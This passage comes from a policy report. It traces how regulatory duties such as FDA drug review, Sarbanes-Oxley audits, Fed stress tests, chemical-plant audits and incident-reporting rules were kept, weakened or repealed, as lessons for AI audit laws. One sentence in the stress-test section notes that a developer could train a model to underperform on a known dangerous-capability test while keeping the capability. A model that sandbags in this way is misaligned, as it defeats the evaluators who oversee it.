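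The sunset applies only to the fees. If they lapsed, a company would still need approval before selling a drug, but the FDA would have fewer people to review applications. The industry therefore has an urgent reason to keep its regulator funded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) calls on Congress to renew the fees well before the deadline. It says the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug in 1992, compared with a median of 12 months today for standard applications and 8 for urgent ones. The Chamber credits the fees with the whole improvement. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, but the letter is good evidence that businesses value faster reviews.

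Frontier developers have no such reason to want a well-staffed regulator. Larkfield released Heron without waiting for anyone's approval, so understaffing at California's emergency office would not delay its next model. A law that required an official's approval before release would meet far more opposition, but if it passed, developers might lobby for the agency's budget.

This kind of funding also gives the industry influence over how the agency works, because the FDA negotiates its deadlines with the companies it regulates. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than other drugs, which suggests that the deadlines may sometimes have led the FDA to rush approvals. The FDA disputed some of their data. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials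 top of mind* that the fee pays for timely reviews and "does not buy yes".

In 2026 the FDA weakened its testing requirement without a change to the statute. In February, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the FDA would normally ask for one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can come from animal models or similar drugs. Martin Makary was then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad headed the agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the policy change needed no new legal authority because the 1997 law already allowed single-trial approvals. AJMC expects the change to matter most for common diseases, since many cancer and rare-disease drugs already won approval on one trial.

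The FDA's two-trial norm had no explicit basis in the statute, yet it lasted for decades, with a growing list of exceptions, until Makary and Prasad replaced it in a journal article. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials were worried about how the agency had developed and announced the change. Makary and Prasad both left that spring, and BioSpace reported that some of the FDA's recommendations to developers then changed again. Their successors could restore the two-trial norm as easily as it was replaced.

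### Audits of financial controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls every year and an outside auditor to give its own opinion on them. Internal controls are the checks that stop errors and theft from corrupting a company's accounts, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Of the four cases, Section 404 is the closest to the audits that Illinois will require of AI developers, because the auditor examines procedures and the audited company pays for the audit.

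The early cost estimates were much too low. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that the section's requirements for managers would cost an average of $91,000 a year. Two years later a survey by Financial Executives International, which covered mostly large companies, found an average first-year cost of about $4.4 million for the whole section. The two figures cover different work at different companies, but opponents have cited the gap ever since. Regulators adopted a less prescriptive auditing standard in 2007, and an SEC survey found that the average company's yearly cost fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

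Large companies paid their set-up costs in 2004 and 2005. After that, the main dispute was over smaller companies, which had not started paying for the outside audit because the SEC kept postponing it for them. Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. This fits the sunk-cost argument, since companies that had built their systems mostly came to accept the rule, while those that had yet to build them continued to lobby against it. However, company size could also explain the pattern, because a small company has more reason to object to a large fixed cost whether or not it has already paid.

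Each later exemption freed a larger or different group of companies from the outside audit. The thresholds are mostly based on public float, the market value of the shares that ordinary investors hold.

| Year | Who acted | Companies freed from the outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress | Public float under $75 million |
| 2012 | Congress | Newly listed companies with revenue under $1 billion, for up to five years |
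| 2020 | SEC | Revenue under $100 million, if public float is under $700 million |
| 2026 (proposal) | SEC | Public float under $2 billion, or less than five years of public reporting |

Economists have used the thresholds to study whether the audit is worth its price. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that section 404 made reported earnings more cautious but reduced the market value of small companies. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, while those among them that failed to find and fix weak controls lost $719 million in later earnings. This suggests that the exemption cost companies more than it saved them overall. But every exempt company saved on fees, while the losses fell on a minority that didn't know it was at risk, which helps explain why companies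 kept asking for exemptions.

The audit firms' trade body and large institutional investors opposed the 2010 exemption but failed to stop it. As theory predicted, auditors defended an audit that earned them fees. But the smallest companies brought in a small share of those fees, so the profession had much less to lose from the exemption than from repeal.

The SEC's current proposal goes much further. It would raise the main threshold from $700 million to $2 billion and exempt about 81% of reporting companies from the audit, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. Those companies account for only 6.5% of total public float. The share of companies in the top category would fall from 35.4% to 19.2%, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Significant Amendments to Filer Status and Disclosure Requirements*. With around 6,000 companies filing, the number in that category would drop from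 about 2,100 to 1,150, and many mid-sized companies below it would also be exempt from the audit. Managers at every company would still have to assess their own controls, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes.

Four-fifths of companies would therefore face no outside check on their controls, but more than nine-tenths of the money would still be in companies that faced one. A threshold in an AI law could produce the same split, exempting most developers but covering most computing power. That would be reassuring only if larger developers' models were more dangerous.

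The SEC argues that heavy reporting duties discourage companies from listing. Mondaq's *The SEC's Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status* reports that the number of domestic companies filing with the SEC fell from 9,208 in 2009 to 5,466 in 2024. Mergers and the growth of private investment probably account for some of that decline, and the outside audit requirement was already five years old when the decline began. Public comments on the proposed rule were divided, and the SEC could adopt it as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

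The SEC can attempt a change this large without Congress because in 2010 Congress exempted every company outside two categories and left the SEC to define them. Redefining the categories changes which companies the statute covers. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, doubts that Congress meant to delegate so much, and objects that the proposal would turn a temporary on-ramp for new companies into a permanent default. A court may agree with him, but it can rule only if someone sues.

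### Bank stress tests

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Fed ran the first one during the financial crisis in 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a yearly test compulsory for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Since 2020, the results have set part of each bank's capital requirement, the amount of its funding that must come from shareholders rather than borrowing. Shareholder funding is more expensive than borrowing, so a bad result costs a bank money for as long as the higher requirement applies.

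Banks spent years building systems for stress tests and still opposed the tests. The running cost includes the extra capital banks must hold and can far exceed the set-up cost, so the money they had already spent did little to reduce their opposition.

Coverage shrank first, when Congress in 2018 raised the threshold for mandatory stress tests to $250 billion in assets and let the Fed decide which banks between $100 billion and $250 billion to keep testing. The bill passed the Senate 67 to 31, with 17 votes from the Democratic side. The Fed tested 35 banks in 2018 and 18 in 2019. It later moved most mid-sized banks to testing every other year, so the number tested rose from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026 with no change in the law.

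Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets, a few years after its chief executive had lobbied Congress to raise the asset threshold for mandatory stress tests. The 2010 law would have required the bank to take a test every year, but under the 2018 law its first was not due until 2024. In his review of the failure, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first but also found that the looser rules after 2018 had made supervision less effective.

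Extending the Fed's stress test to Silicon Valley Bank might not have saved it, however. The bank lost money on its bonds because interest rates rose, while the Fed's 2022 test simulated a recession in which rates fell. Evaluators of AI models will recognise the problem of testing for the wrong danger.

Congress did not restore the old threshold, even after a bank failure of that size. In July 2023 regulators proposed tougher capital rules for banks above $100 billion. The banks campaigned hard against the rules, and the regulators had not adopted them when the Fed's leadership changed in 2025. The failure drew attention to supporters of strict rules for about two years but led to very little new law.

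The industry then challenged the content of the test. Bank lobbies sued the Fed in December 2024, complaining that it used secret models to calculate binding capital requirements. The US Chamber of Commerce, which wants Congress to fund drug reviews, nevertheless joined this attempt to curb bank tests. Hintze (2026) reports that the lawsuit spurred changes the largest banks had long wanted, and that Randal Quarles had argued for them inside the Fed as vice chair from 2017 to 2021.

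In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose its stress-test models and take public comments on them every year. Barr (2025) voted against the package and warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that banks would game a test they could see in advance, creating "illusory comfort" about their strength. His successor, Michelle Bowman, answered that the changes would end an "opaque and unnecessarily unpredictable framework", according to Schroeder (2026) in *Fed's Bowman says changes to bank stress test coming soon*.

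Both sides have a point. A bank will struggle to plan for its capital requirement, or contest a mistake in it, if it has never seen the equations regulators use to calculate it. But regulators learn less from a test if they publish it in advance. AI regulators face the same choice, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a test for dangerous capabilities could train its model to do badly on them while keeping the capability.

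While the Fed considered comments, it suspended the link between test results and capital requirements. It announced in June 2026 that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum capital in a hypothetical recession that cost them $708 billion in loan losses, and that the results would not change any bank's requirement until 2027 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The test was still legally required and ran on schedule that year, but it lost its main practical consequence.

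Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two results. If a bank's projected loss worsens from 3% to 5%, its buffer will rise to 4% in the first year and reach 5% only if the next test is equally bad. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. One change makes the test harder for banks with large trading businesses, which will face two market shocks each year and be judged on the worse one. Barr dissented again, predicting that the rules would significantly weaken the test.

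If the Fed's forecast is right, the test will lose little of its content at first. Barr worries about what will happen once banks have studied the models for several years, and figures from 2026 can't settle that. The law still requires the test, but its only prominent defender in this last round was a member of the board that voted to change it. Depositors and taxpayers benefit from safer banks but don't lobby over scenario design.

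### Outside audits of chemical plants

About 12,000 American plants hold enough toxic or flammable material to fall under the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program. Since 1996, each has had to plan for accidents, and most have had to check their own compliance every three years. The dispute is over whether an outsider should do this check after an accident.

President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in 2013, the year an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The review led to a rule that EPA published in January 2017, a week before Obama left office. It required companies to commission audits, study safer technology and give the public more information, and gave them until 2021 or 2022 to comply. The first Trump administration postponed the rule and then mostly repealed it. The repeal came before the compliance dates, as Mondaq's *RMP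 Rulemaking Redux* recounts, so the audit duty ended before any audit was required.

The Biden administration restored the audit rule in March 2024, early enough that the next Congress could not overturn it under the Congressional Review Act. But it set the compliance date for audits at May 10, 2027, more than two years into the next presidency. In March 2025 the second Trump administration announced it was reconsidering the rule, and in February 2026 it proposed to undo much of it.

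EPA proposed either rescinding all the audit requirements or keeping them only for plants with two reportable accidents within five years, and ending that requirement after ten years, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that a final rule should follow later in the year. If EPA rescinds all the requirements before May 2027, it will have removed the same duty twice before anyone had to comply with it.

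EPA argues that the extra duties duplicate workplace-safety rules and that plants were getting safer without them. It cites a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, as Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* explains. The outside audits never took effect, so they can't have caused the decline. The decline doesn't show whether audits would have prevented some of the remaining 81 accidents, and nobody can find out from American data as long as each government cancels the audit requirement before it takes effect.

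Community and health groups, including Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment (2026), defended the audits in joint comments they filed on the proposal in May. In *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*, an advocate from the Union of Concerned Scientists describes a meeting with a senior EPA official at which she was repeatedly asked for proof that the 2024 rule should stay. She argues that EPA staff had already made that case when they wrote the rule, and that the proposal follows an industry "wish list".

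No auditor depends on these audits for a living, though. Even if all 81 accidents in 2023 had led to an outside audit at a hypothetical price of $100,000, the national market would have been worth about $8 million a year, spread among engineering firms with plenty of other work. The narrower option would shrink it further. Yearly audits of a few AI developers might also be a small market, but the same auditors would have work every year, whereas a chemical-plant auditor would have to wait for an accident.

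### Comparing the four

| | Drug trials | Audits of financial controls | Bank stress tests | Outside audits of chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Since 1962 | Since 2002 | Since 2010 | 2017 to 2019, and since 2024 |
| Coverage | Nearly all new drugs | Smaller after three exemptions, with a fourth pending | Smaller since 2018 | No plant has yet had to comply |
| Content | One trial by default instead of two | Lighter since 2007 | Heavier in 2020, softer from 2026 | Untested |
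| Enforcement | No sale without approval | Regulators can punish companies and auditors | Results set capital, except during the freeze | None so far |
| Use | Decides every approval | Investors and managers read the opinions | Supervisors and banks rely on it | None |

Only drug approval looks entrenched. After more than sixty years, its opponents argue about how many trials to require and how quickly to review them, and the companies it burdens lobby to keep the agency funded. Financial-control audits and stress tests still apply to large firms, but smaller firms have been exempted. Audit requirements for chemical plants have been adopted and withdrawn as presidents changed.

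Legal form explains the first row of the table well. Congress wrote the first three duties into statutes, and all three are in force. The chemical audits rest on an agency rule, which each new administration could rescind if it gave acceptable reasons. The Trump administration removed them in 2019 without a vote in Congress, whereas it would have needed 60 senators to repeal section 404.

Legal form explains less about the other rows. The 1996 core of the chemical programme is also an agency rule, and it has survived five changes of party in the White House. This is partly because the Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate accident prevention, but also because plants had built their safety systems around the core and the workplace-safety rules demand much the same things. The FDA's two-trial norm also lasted for decades, though it was only an agency's interpretation of a statute. Having requirements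 in statute, meanwhile, did not stop Congress from raising the stress-test threshold with bipartisan votes, or the SEC from proposing to change its definitions to exempt most companies from section 404.

Organised support fits those changes better. Drug companies need a working regulator, so enforcement has stayed strong. Auditors and institutional investors care most about large companies, and the audit of large companies is the part of the rule that survives. Stress tests have few defenders outside the Fed, and the Fed softened them once its leadership wanted to. The defenders of chemical audits have influence mainly when Democrats hold the White House, so they can restore the rule but can't keep it in place.

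So legal form seems to explain better whether a duty stays on the books, and organised support explains better how much of it remains. This is a judgement based on only four cases, and a third explanation, that duties are more likely to survive if they take effect quickly, fits almost as well. Large companies had to produce their first section 404 audits about two years after the act, and the Fed had run a stress test before Congress required one. Chemical plants had four years to comply under the first rule and three under the second, and both times a hostile administration took office before the deadline. The Illinois audits are more secure than the chemical audits because a statute requires them, but they have the same weakness, because no developer has to hire an auditor until 2028.

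## Case histories of compulsory incident reporting in other industries

Hardly anyone earns a living from incident reports, so a reporting duty will have few defenders unless people come to rely on the data. Three of the six duties below cover incidents such as air accidents, data breaches and crashes involving automated driving. The other three make companies disclose their toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions or owners. Later governments tried to cut back all three disclosure duties, so those cases help show who defends reporting when it is threatened. Like the audit cases, the six are well-known examples rather than a representative sample.

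### Air accidents and near misses

American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, immediately after an accident that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages the aircraft. Federal officials have investigated air accidents since 1926, and the board now receives notice of more than a thousand a year. Manufacturers use its findings to correct designs, and airlines use them to retrain crews. Airlines have not campaigned to abolish the duty. They could seldom hide a crash, and when a rival's aircraft crashes, airlines that fly the same model want to know why.

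Near misses are much easier to hide than crashes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names from the reports before sharing them, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent in roughly two million reports.

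Denmark provides better evidence on compulsory reporting than NASA's scheme, which is voluntary. Danish air traffic controllers used to report very few near misses, because they risked punishment and journalists could obtain the reports. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred punishment of controllers who reported. According to Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, reports rose from about 15 in the year before the change to more than 900 in the first year after it. The reform introduced the duty and the protection together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the increase. The European Union now requires pilots, controllers and others to report many kinds of safety-related event within 72 hours, and gives them similar protection.

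Protecting people who file reports probably helps a reporting duty last because it reduces the main motive for opposing the duty, which is fear that a report will be used against the person who filed it. Protection also brings in more reports, which makes people more likely to depend on the database. But aviation protects individuals better than companies. The safety board names the airline when it publishes its findings, although federal law keeps the board's accident reports out of damages suits. Under the AI laws, the company itself files the report, so shielding employees from punishment would do less to reduce opposition.

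### Data breaches

California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, after a hacker broke into a state payroll database that held details of about 265,000 public employees. From July 2003, companies that lost certain personal data about Californians had to notify the affected people of the loss.

The law's effect was unusually clear in early 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals had posed as customers and bought personal records from it. The company first wrote only to the people the law required it to notify, about 35,000 Californians. It wrote to about 110,000 people elsewhere after attorneys general in other states objected. In this case, the duty not only stayed in force but also affected whom the company told.

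Most states copied California's data-breach notification law within three years, and the last two, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018. A national company would now save very little if one state repealed its law, because the company would still have to send notices in the other 49. Industry has instead asked for a single federal law that would pre-empt the state ones. Congress has debated such bills since 2005 without passing any. In 2015, 47 attorneys general signed a letter opposing pre-emption.

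Attorneys general use breach notices to open investigations, class-action lawyers use them to find clients, and insurers use them to price policies that cover cyberattacks. They have many incidents to draw on, as the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit group, counted 3,158 data compromises in the United States in 2024. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. Few voters would notice a change that small, so the lawyers and officials are probably more important to the laws' survival.

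Under the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018, an organisation must report a data breach to a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 reports a day in the year to January 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the rule by requiring reports only for high-risk breaches and allowing 96 hours. The European Parliament and national governments must agree before the change can take effect.

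The proposal would keep the separate duty to warn people when a breach puts them at high risk. It would cut reports of less serious breaches, which only regulators see and hardly anyone outside government depends on. Regulators might make better use of fewer reports. California, meanwhile, has tightened its law, and since January 2026 companies there have normally had 30 days to notify the people affected by a breach.

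### The Toxics Release Inventory

A gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Two years later Congress required American factories to disclose how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. By 2006 the resulting inventory covered about 650 chemicals and 23,000 facilities.

People began using the data almost immediately. When EPA published the first figures in June 1989, journalists ranked the worst polluters. The economist James Hamilton estimated that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of publication. Campaign groups put the figures online so that people could look up nearby factories, and state officials used them to set priorities.

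In 2005 EPA announced plans to collect the reports every other year and to let more factories use a short form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. More than 120,000 people and organisations commented, and nearly all opposed the changes. EPA kept annual reporting, but in December 2006 it raised the limit for the short form from 500 pounds of a chemical to 5,000, provided that no more than 2,000 pounds was released into the environment.

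The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, calculated that more than 3,500 facilities could stop publishing any quantities. The average saving for an eligible facility was less than $900 a year. Twelve states sued EPA in 2007. In March 2009, two months after President Obama took office, Congress ended the dispute by restoring the old limits in a spending law.

The users were numerous and well organised in 2006 but still lost on the short form. Their opposition may have saved yearly reporting, but it took two elections to undo the short-form change. The reporting duty has since grown. In 2019 a Republican Senate and a Democratic House extended it to 172 PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and President Trump signed the law.

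### Greenhouse gas reports

Large American emitters have reported their greenhouse gas emissions to EPA every year since 2011. About 8,200 facilities and suppliers file reports, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*. In September 2025, EPA proposed ending the requirement for 46 of the 47 source categories. In the remaining category, petroleum and natural gas, the proposal would permanently exempt local gas distributors and suspend the requirement for everyone else until the 2034 reporting year, according to EPA's February 2026 rule.

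Many of the companies that file emissions reports asked EPA to keep the reporting requirement. Shell, Exxon, the American Petroleum Institute and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to its repeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republicans and fossil fuel industry ask Trump EPA to keep emissions reporting* (2025). Kevin Cramer, a Republican senator from North Dakota, told the paper that "the people that support it are the ones that are reporting".

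Tax credits are one reason oil companies asked EPA not to cut its reporting programme. A company can claim a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it captures and stores underground, but for permanent storage it must verify the amount through the programme. In a letter posted by the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, Cramer and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, put investment in carbon capture at $77.5 billion. Companies also feared for exports. Insurance Journal's *Why Big Oil Is Asking EPA Not to Cut its Polluter Reporting* (2025) reported warnings that losing the data could hurt sales of liquefied gas to Asia and Europe, where buyers increasingly want fuel with lower emissions.

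The oil and gas industry was defending the most expensive part of the programme. EPA estimated the yearly cost of reporting at $303 million, of which $256 million fell on petroleum and gas. That averages about $111,000 for each of the nearly 2,300 facilities in that category, compared with about $8,000 for each of the other 5,900 or so. These averages are rough because the counts come from different years, but they suggest that cost alone did not determine which industries wanted repeal.

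#### Sunk costs and the threat of state rules

Business Roundtable's *Comments on EPA's Proposed "Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program"* contains something close to the sunk-cost argument. The Roundtable, an association of chief executives, told EPA that companies had already bought equipment and software and trained staff, and that this one-time spending far exceeded the continuing cost of reporting. It added that if the federal programme ended, states and foreign governments would probably write their own rules, and complying with all of them would cost more than EPA expected to save.

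The threat of replacement rules adds a term to the earlier arithmetic. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of the federal duty, $b$ the yearly value of the data to the company, and $r$ the expected yearly cost of the rules that would follow repeal. A company that has already paid for set-up prefers to keep the duty if

$$b + r > c$$

Suppose that reporting costs a company $40,000 a year and gives it data worth $10,000. If the federal duty is repealed, there is a 50% chance that states will impose duties costing the company $90,000 a year, so the expected cost of state duties, $r$, is $45,000. The company is then $15,000 a year better off keeping the federal duty. If federal law also barred states from imposing their own duties, $r$ would be zero, and the company would gain $30,000 a year from repeal.

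This kind of business support depends on states remaining free to act, so a federal limit on state rules would remove one reason companies have to defend the federal rule. Some companies are already trying to limit the states. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* describes a lawsuit in which a refiners' trade group argues that the federal Clean Air Act pre-empts New York's new reporting programme.

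#### Support for the programme, opposition to its methane rules

The same companies wanted to change what they had to report. In 2024 the Biden administration revised the methods for estimating methane from oil and gas sites and required companies to report large leaks they had not previously counted. One consultant predicted that some companies' reported emissions would rise fourfold to tenfold. Industry groups sued. After Trump returned to office, they lobbied EPA to loosen the methane rules but keep the wider programme, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that obtained EPA records through a freedom of information request.

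In a letter to Trump's transition team, the American Gas Association asked that EPA maintain the data its members used to show investors their progress. It also asked that companies have more freedom to use their own emission factors, the multipliers that turn a count of equipment into an estimate of emissions. Company measurements can be more accurate than national averages, so the second request may not have been an attempt to hide pollution. But a Stanford-led study in 2024 found average emissions about three times as high as EPA's estimates, so a method that produced lower figures would have moved reported emissions further from that finding.

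This looks like the mixture of support and capture that theory predicts. The companies had equally good reasons to want official figures and to want those figures to be flattering. Edward Maibach, a specialist in climate communication, told the Archive that oil executives will always prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing all rules would damage their credibility.

Some producers did want to end the programme. The Archive names Continental Resources, oil billionaire Harold Hamm's company, and an allied trade group. The Independent Petroleum Association of America complained that thousands of small producers would have to pay just to confirm that they fell below the reporting threshold. Smaller producers earn less from carbon storage or exports, so the data are worth less to them.

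#### A coalition that EPA could divide

Several defenders cared mainly about the part of the programme they used. The Republican attorneys general of Nebraska and Iowa wrote to protect the carbon-storage reports because ethanol producers need them for tax credits, but accepted much of the case for cutting regulation. Cozen O'Connor's *AGs From Both Parties Oppose Rollbacks To Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) notes that Democratic attorneys general sent a separate letter. If EPA kept only the storage reports, it might satisfy the ethanol states and lose little else.

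Business Roundtable also suggested a voluntary programme if EPA decided that it had no legal power to compel reports. Environmental groups could hardly accept that, since the worst polluters would have the least reason to volunteer. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, highlights a joint comment from 20 industry associations in favour of the programme, but their support is weak evidence of how many would fight for a compulsory one.

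EPA argues that the Clean Air Act lets it demand information only to carry out other parts of the act, and that it has not used most of the greenhouse gas data for that purpose since 2011. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025) calls this reading novel and narrow, and lists uses of the data that include EPA's own rulemaking, Treasury tax credits and state inventories. If courts accept EPA's reading, a company's dependence on the data may be a good political argument for reporting but not a legal one.

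#### No final decision, and no new data

By early November 2026, EPA had received more than 50,000 comments but had not decided the programme's fate. In February it had expected to finish by July, but in October its administrator, Lee Zeldin, had reportedly not settled even the preliminary scope of a final rule. Opposition from the industry may have caused the delay, but EPA had also lost nearly a quarter of its staff and reorganised the office that runs the programme, so the delay is weak evidence of the users' influence.

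The duty remains in force, but nobody has had to report emissions for 2025. The original deadline was March 31, 2026. EPA moved it to October 30, and then to March 10, 2027, the second time partly because its reporting software was not ready (EPA, 2026). The Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project sued on October 22. Even if they win, users will have waited up to eleven months longer than usual for companies to file.

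States have started to fill the gap in federal greenhouse gas reporting. Colorado made its own forms instead of waiting for EPA's software, and Washington extended reporting to smaller emissions from electricity companies. But at least nine state programmes borrow from the federal rule, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. California adopted a specific dated version of the federal text, so repeal would not affect its programme. New Jersey did not, and repeal could leave part of its programme without a method for measuring emissions. New York adopted a programme partly to protect itself against federal cuts, then postponed enforcement until the end of 2027.

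### Crashes involving automated driving

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered 108 companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report if the system was operating at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. NHTSA said that before the order, timely crash notices were limited and inconsistent across manufacturers. The first published batch, covering about ten months, contained 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with automated driving systems.

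Tesla disliked the order. In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping it. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was then one of Trump's closest advisers. By Reuters' count, Tesla's cars were involved in 40 of the 45 fatal crashes that companies had reported by mid-October. That number exaggerates the difference in safety between Tesla's cars and other companies', because Tesla had many more cars covered by the order and could collect crash data from them remotely.

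NHTSA relaxed its vehicle crash-reporting order in April 2025 but kept it in force. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the order's basic structure did not change.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
| Air bag deployed | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
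| Level 2 car towed away, with no other trigger | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Minor crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or in some other cases |
| Month with nothing to report | Report saying so | No report |
| Estimated yearly paperwork | 31,319 hours | 19,208 hours |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) also keeps penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Most of the reported information remains public, although companies can ask to withhold the written account of a crash. The reporting requirement now runs until April 2028, three years after the amendment. NHTSA had planned to make it permanent through an ordinary regulation, according to Mondaq, but companies were still reporting under the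 temporary order in 2026.

FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) quotes Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, as saying the changes would let manufacturers spend less time on unnecessary process. Some of the agency's other reasons were stronger. One-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies also tended to contact the agency directly after a serious crash. A longer deadline may therefore have hindered investigators very little. Those reasons do less to justify dropping Level 2 tow-away crashes from the reporting requirement, since a crash can wreck a car and reveal a fault without hurting anyone.

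NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which asks the White House budget office to approve three more years of reporting, attributes part of the fall in paperwork to companies' experience. Most have filed for more than five years and have trained staff and established procedures. This is some evidence that the ongoing burden of a reporting duty falls with experience, although NHTSA did not estimate this effect separately from that of the lighter rules.

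The same document calls the reports a primary source of information about possible safety defects. NHTSA has punished companies that omitted information from their reports. In October 2023 a driverless car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and the company's first reports omitted the dragging. Cruise paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in 2024. Journalists and researchers also use the crash data, but NHTSA, which wrote the order, seems to have been its most important defender.

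### Company ownership

The Corporate Transparency Act, a 2021 law requiring companies to report their owners, shows what can happen when almost nobody has begun to use the data. Congress meant the reports mainly for police and banks. The Treasury needed three years to write the rules and build the database, and filing began in January 2024. The Treasury expected 32.6 million companies to report in the first year and estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report.

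Small-business groups challenged the act in court, and in December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the filing requirement nationwide, weeks before most existing companies had to file. The Supreme Court lifted that order in January 2025. By then the Treasury had begun to give government agencies access to the database but had not yet opened it to banks. In March the new administration exempted domestic companies, which made up more than 99% of the companies Congress had meant to cover.

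Transparency campaigners objected, as did some of the members of Congress who had written the act. But no bank yet used the records every day, and few investigators had had time to build a case on them. Warnings to millions of business owners about a new form and a daily fine for not filing it had already created opposition to the act.

### Users, age, cost and legal form

| Duty | Who files | Age when attacked | Legal form | Users at the time | Outcome |
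|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents | Aircraft operators | No serious attack | Statute and agency rules | Many | Intact |
| Data breaches (US) | Most organisations that hold personal data | 3 years | State statutes | Lawyers, officials, insurers | Spread to every state |
| Toxic releases | About 23,000 facilities | 19 years | Statute, with details in agency rules | Many outside EPA | Weakened, then restored |
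| Greenhouse gases | About 8,200 facilities and suppliers | 16 years | Mostly an agency rule | Many, including the filers | Undecided, with reports on hold |
| Automated driving | 108 companies at first | Under 4 years | Agency order | Mainly NHTSA itself | Kept but trimmed |
| Company ownership | 32.6 million companies expected | 4 years, with 14 months of filing | Statute | Very few | Withdrawn for almost all |

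Whether a rule was a statute or an agency order is a poor predictor of how much of it survived. Congress passed the ownership act over a veto, but the act lost nearly all its coverage, while an order that NHTSA could have withdrawn far more easily kept most of its content. The ownership act is still law, which is consistent with the finding from the audit histories that a statute protects a duty's legal existence, but these cases give less reason to expect a statute to protect anything else.

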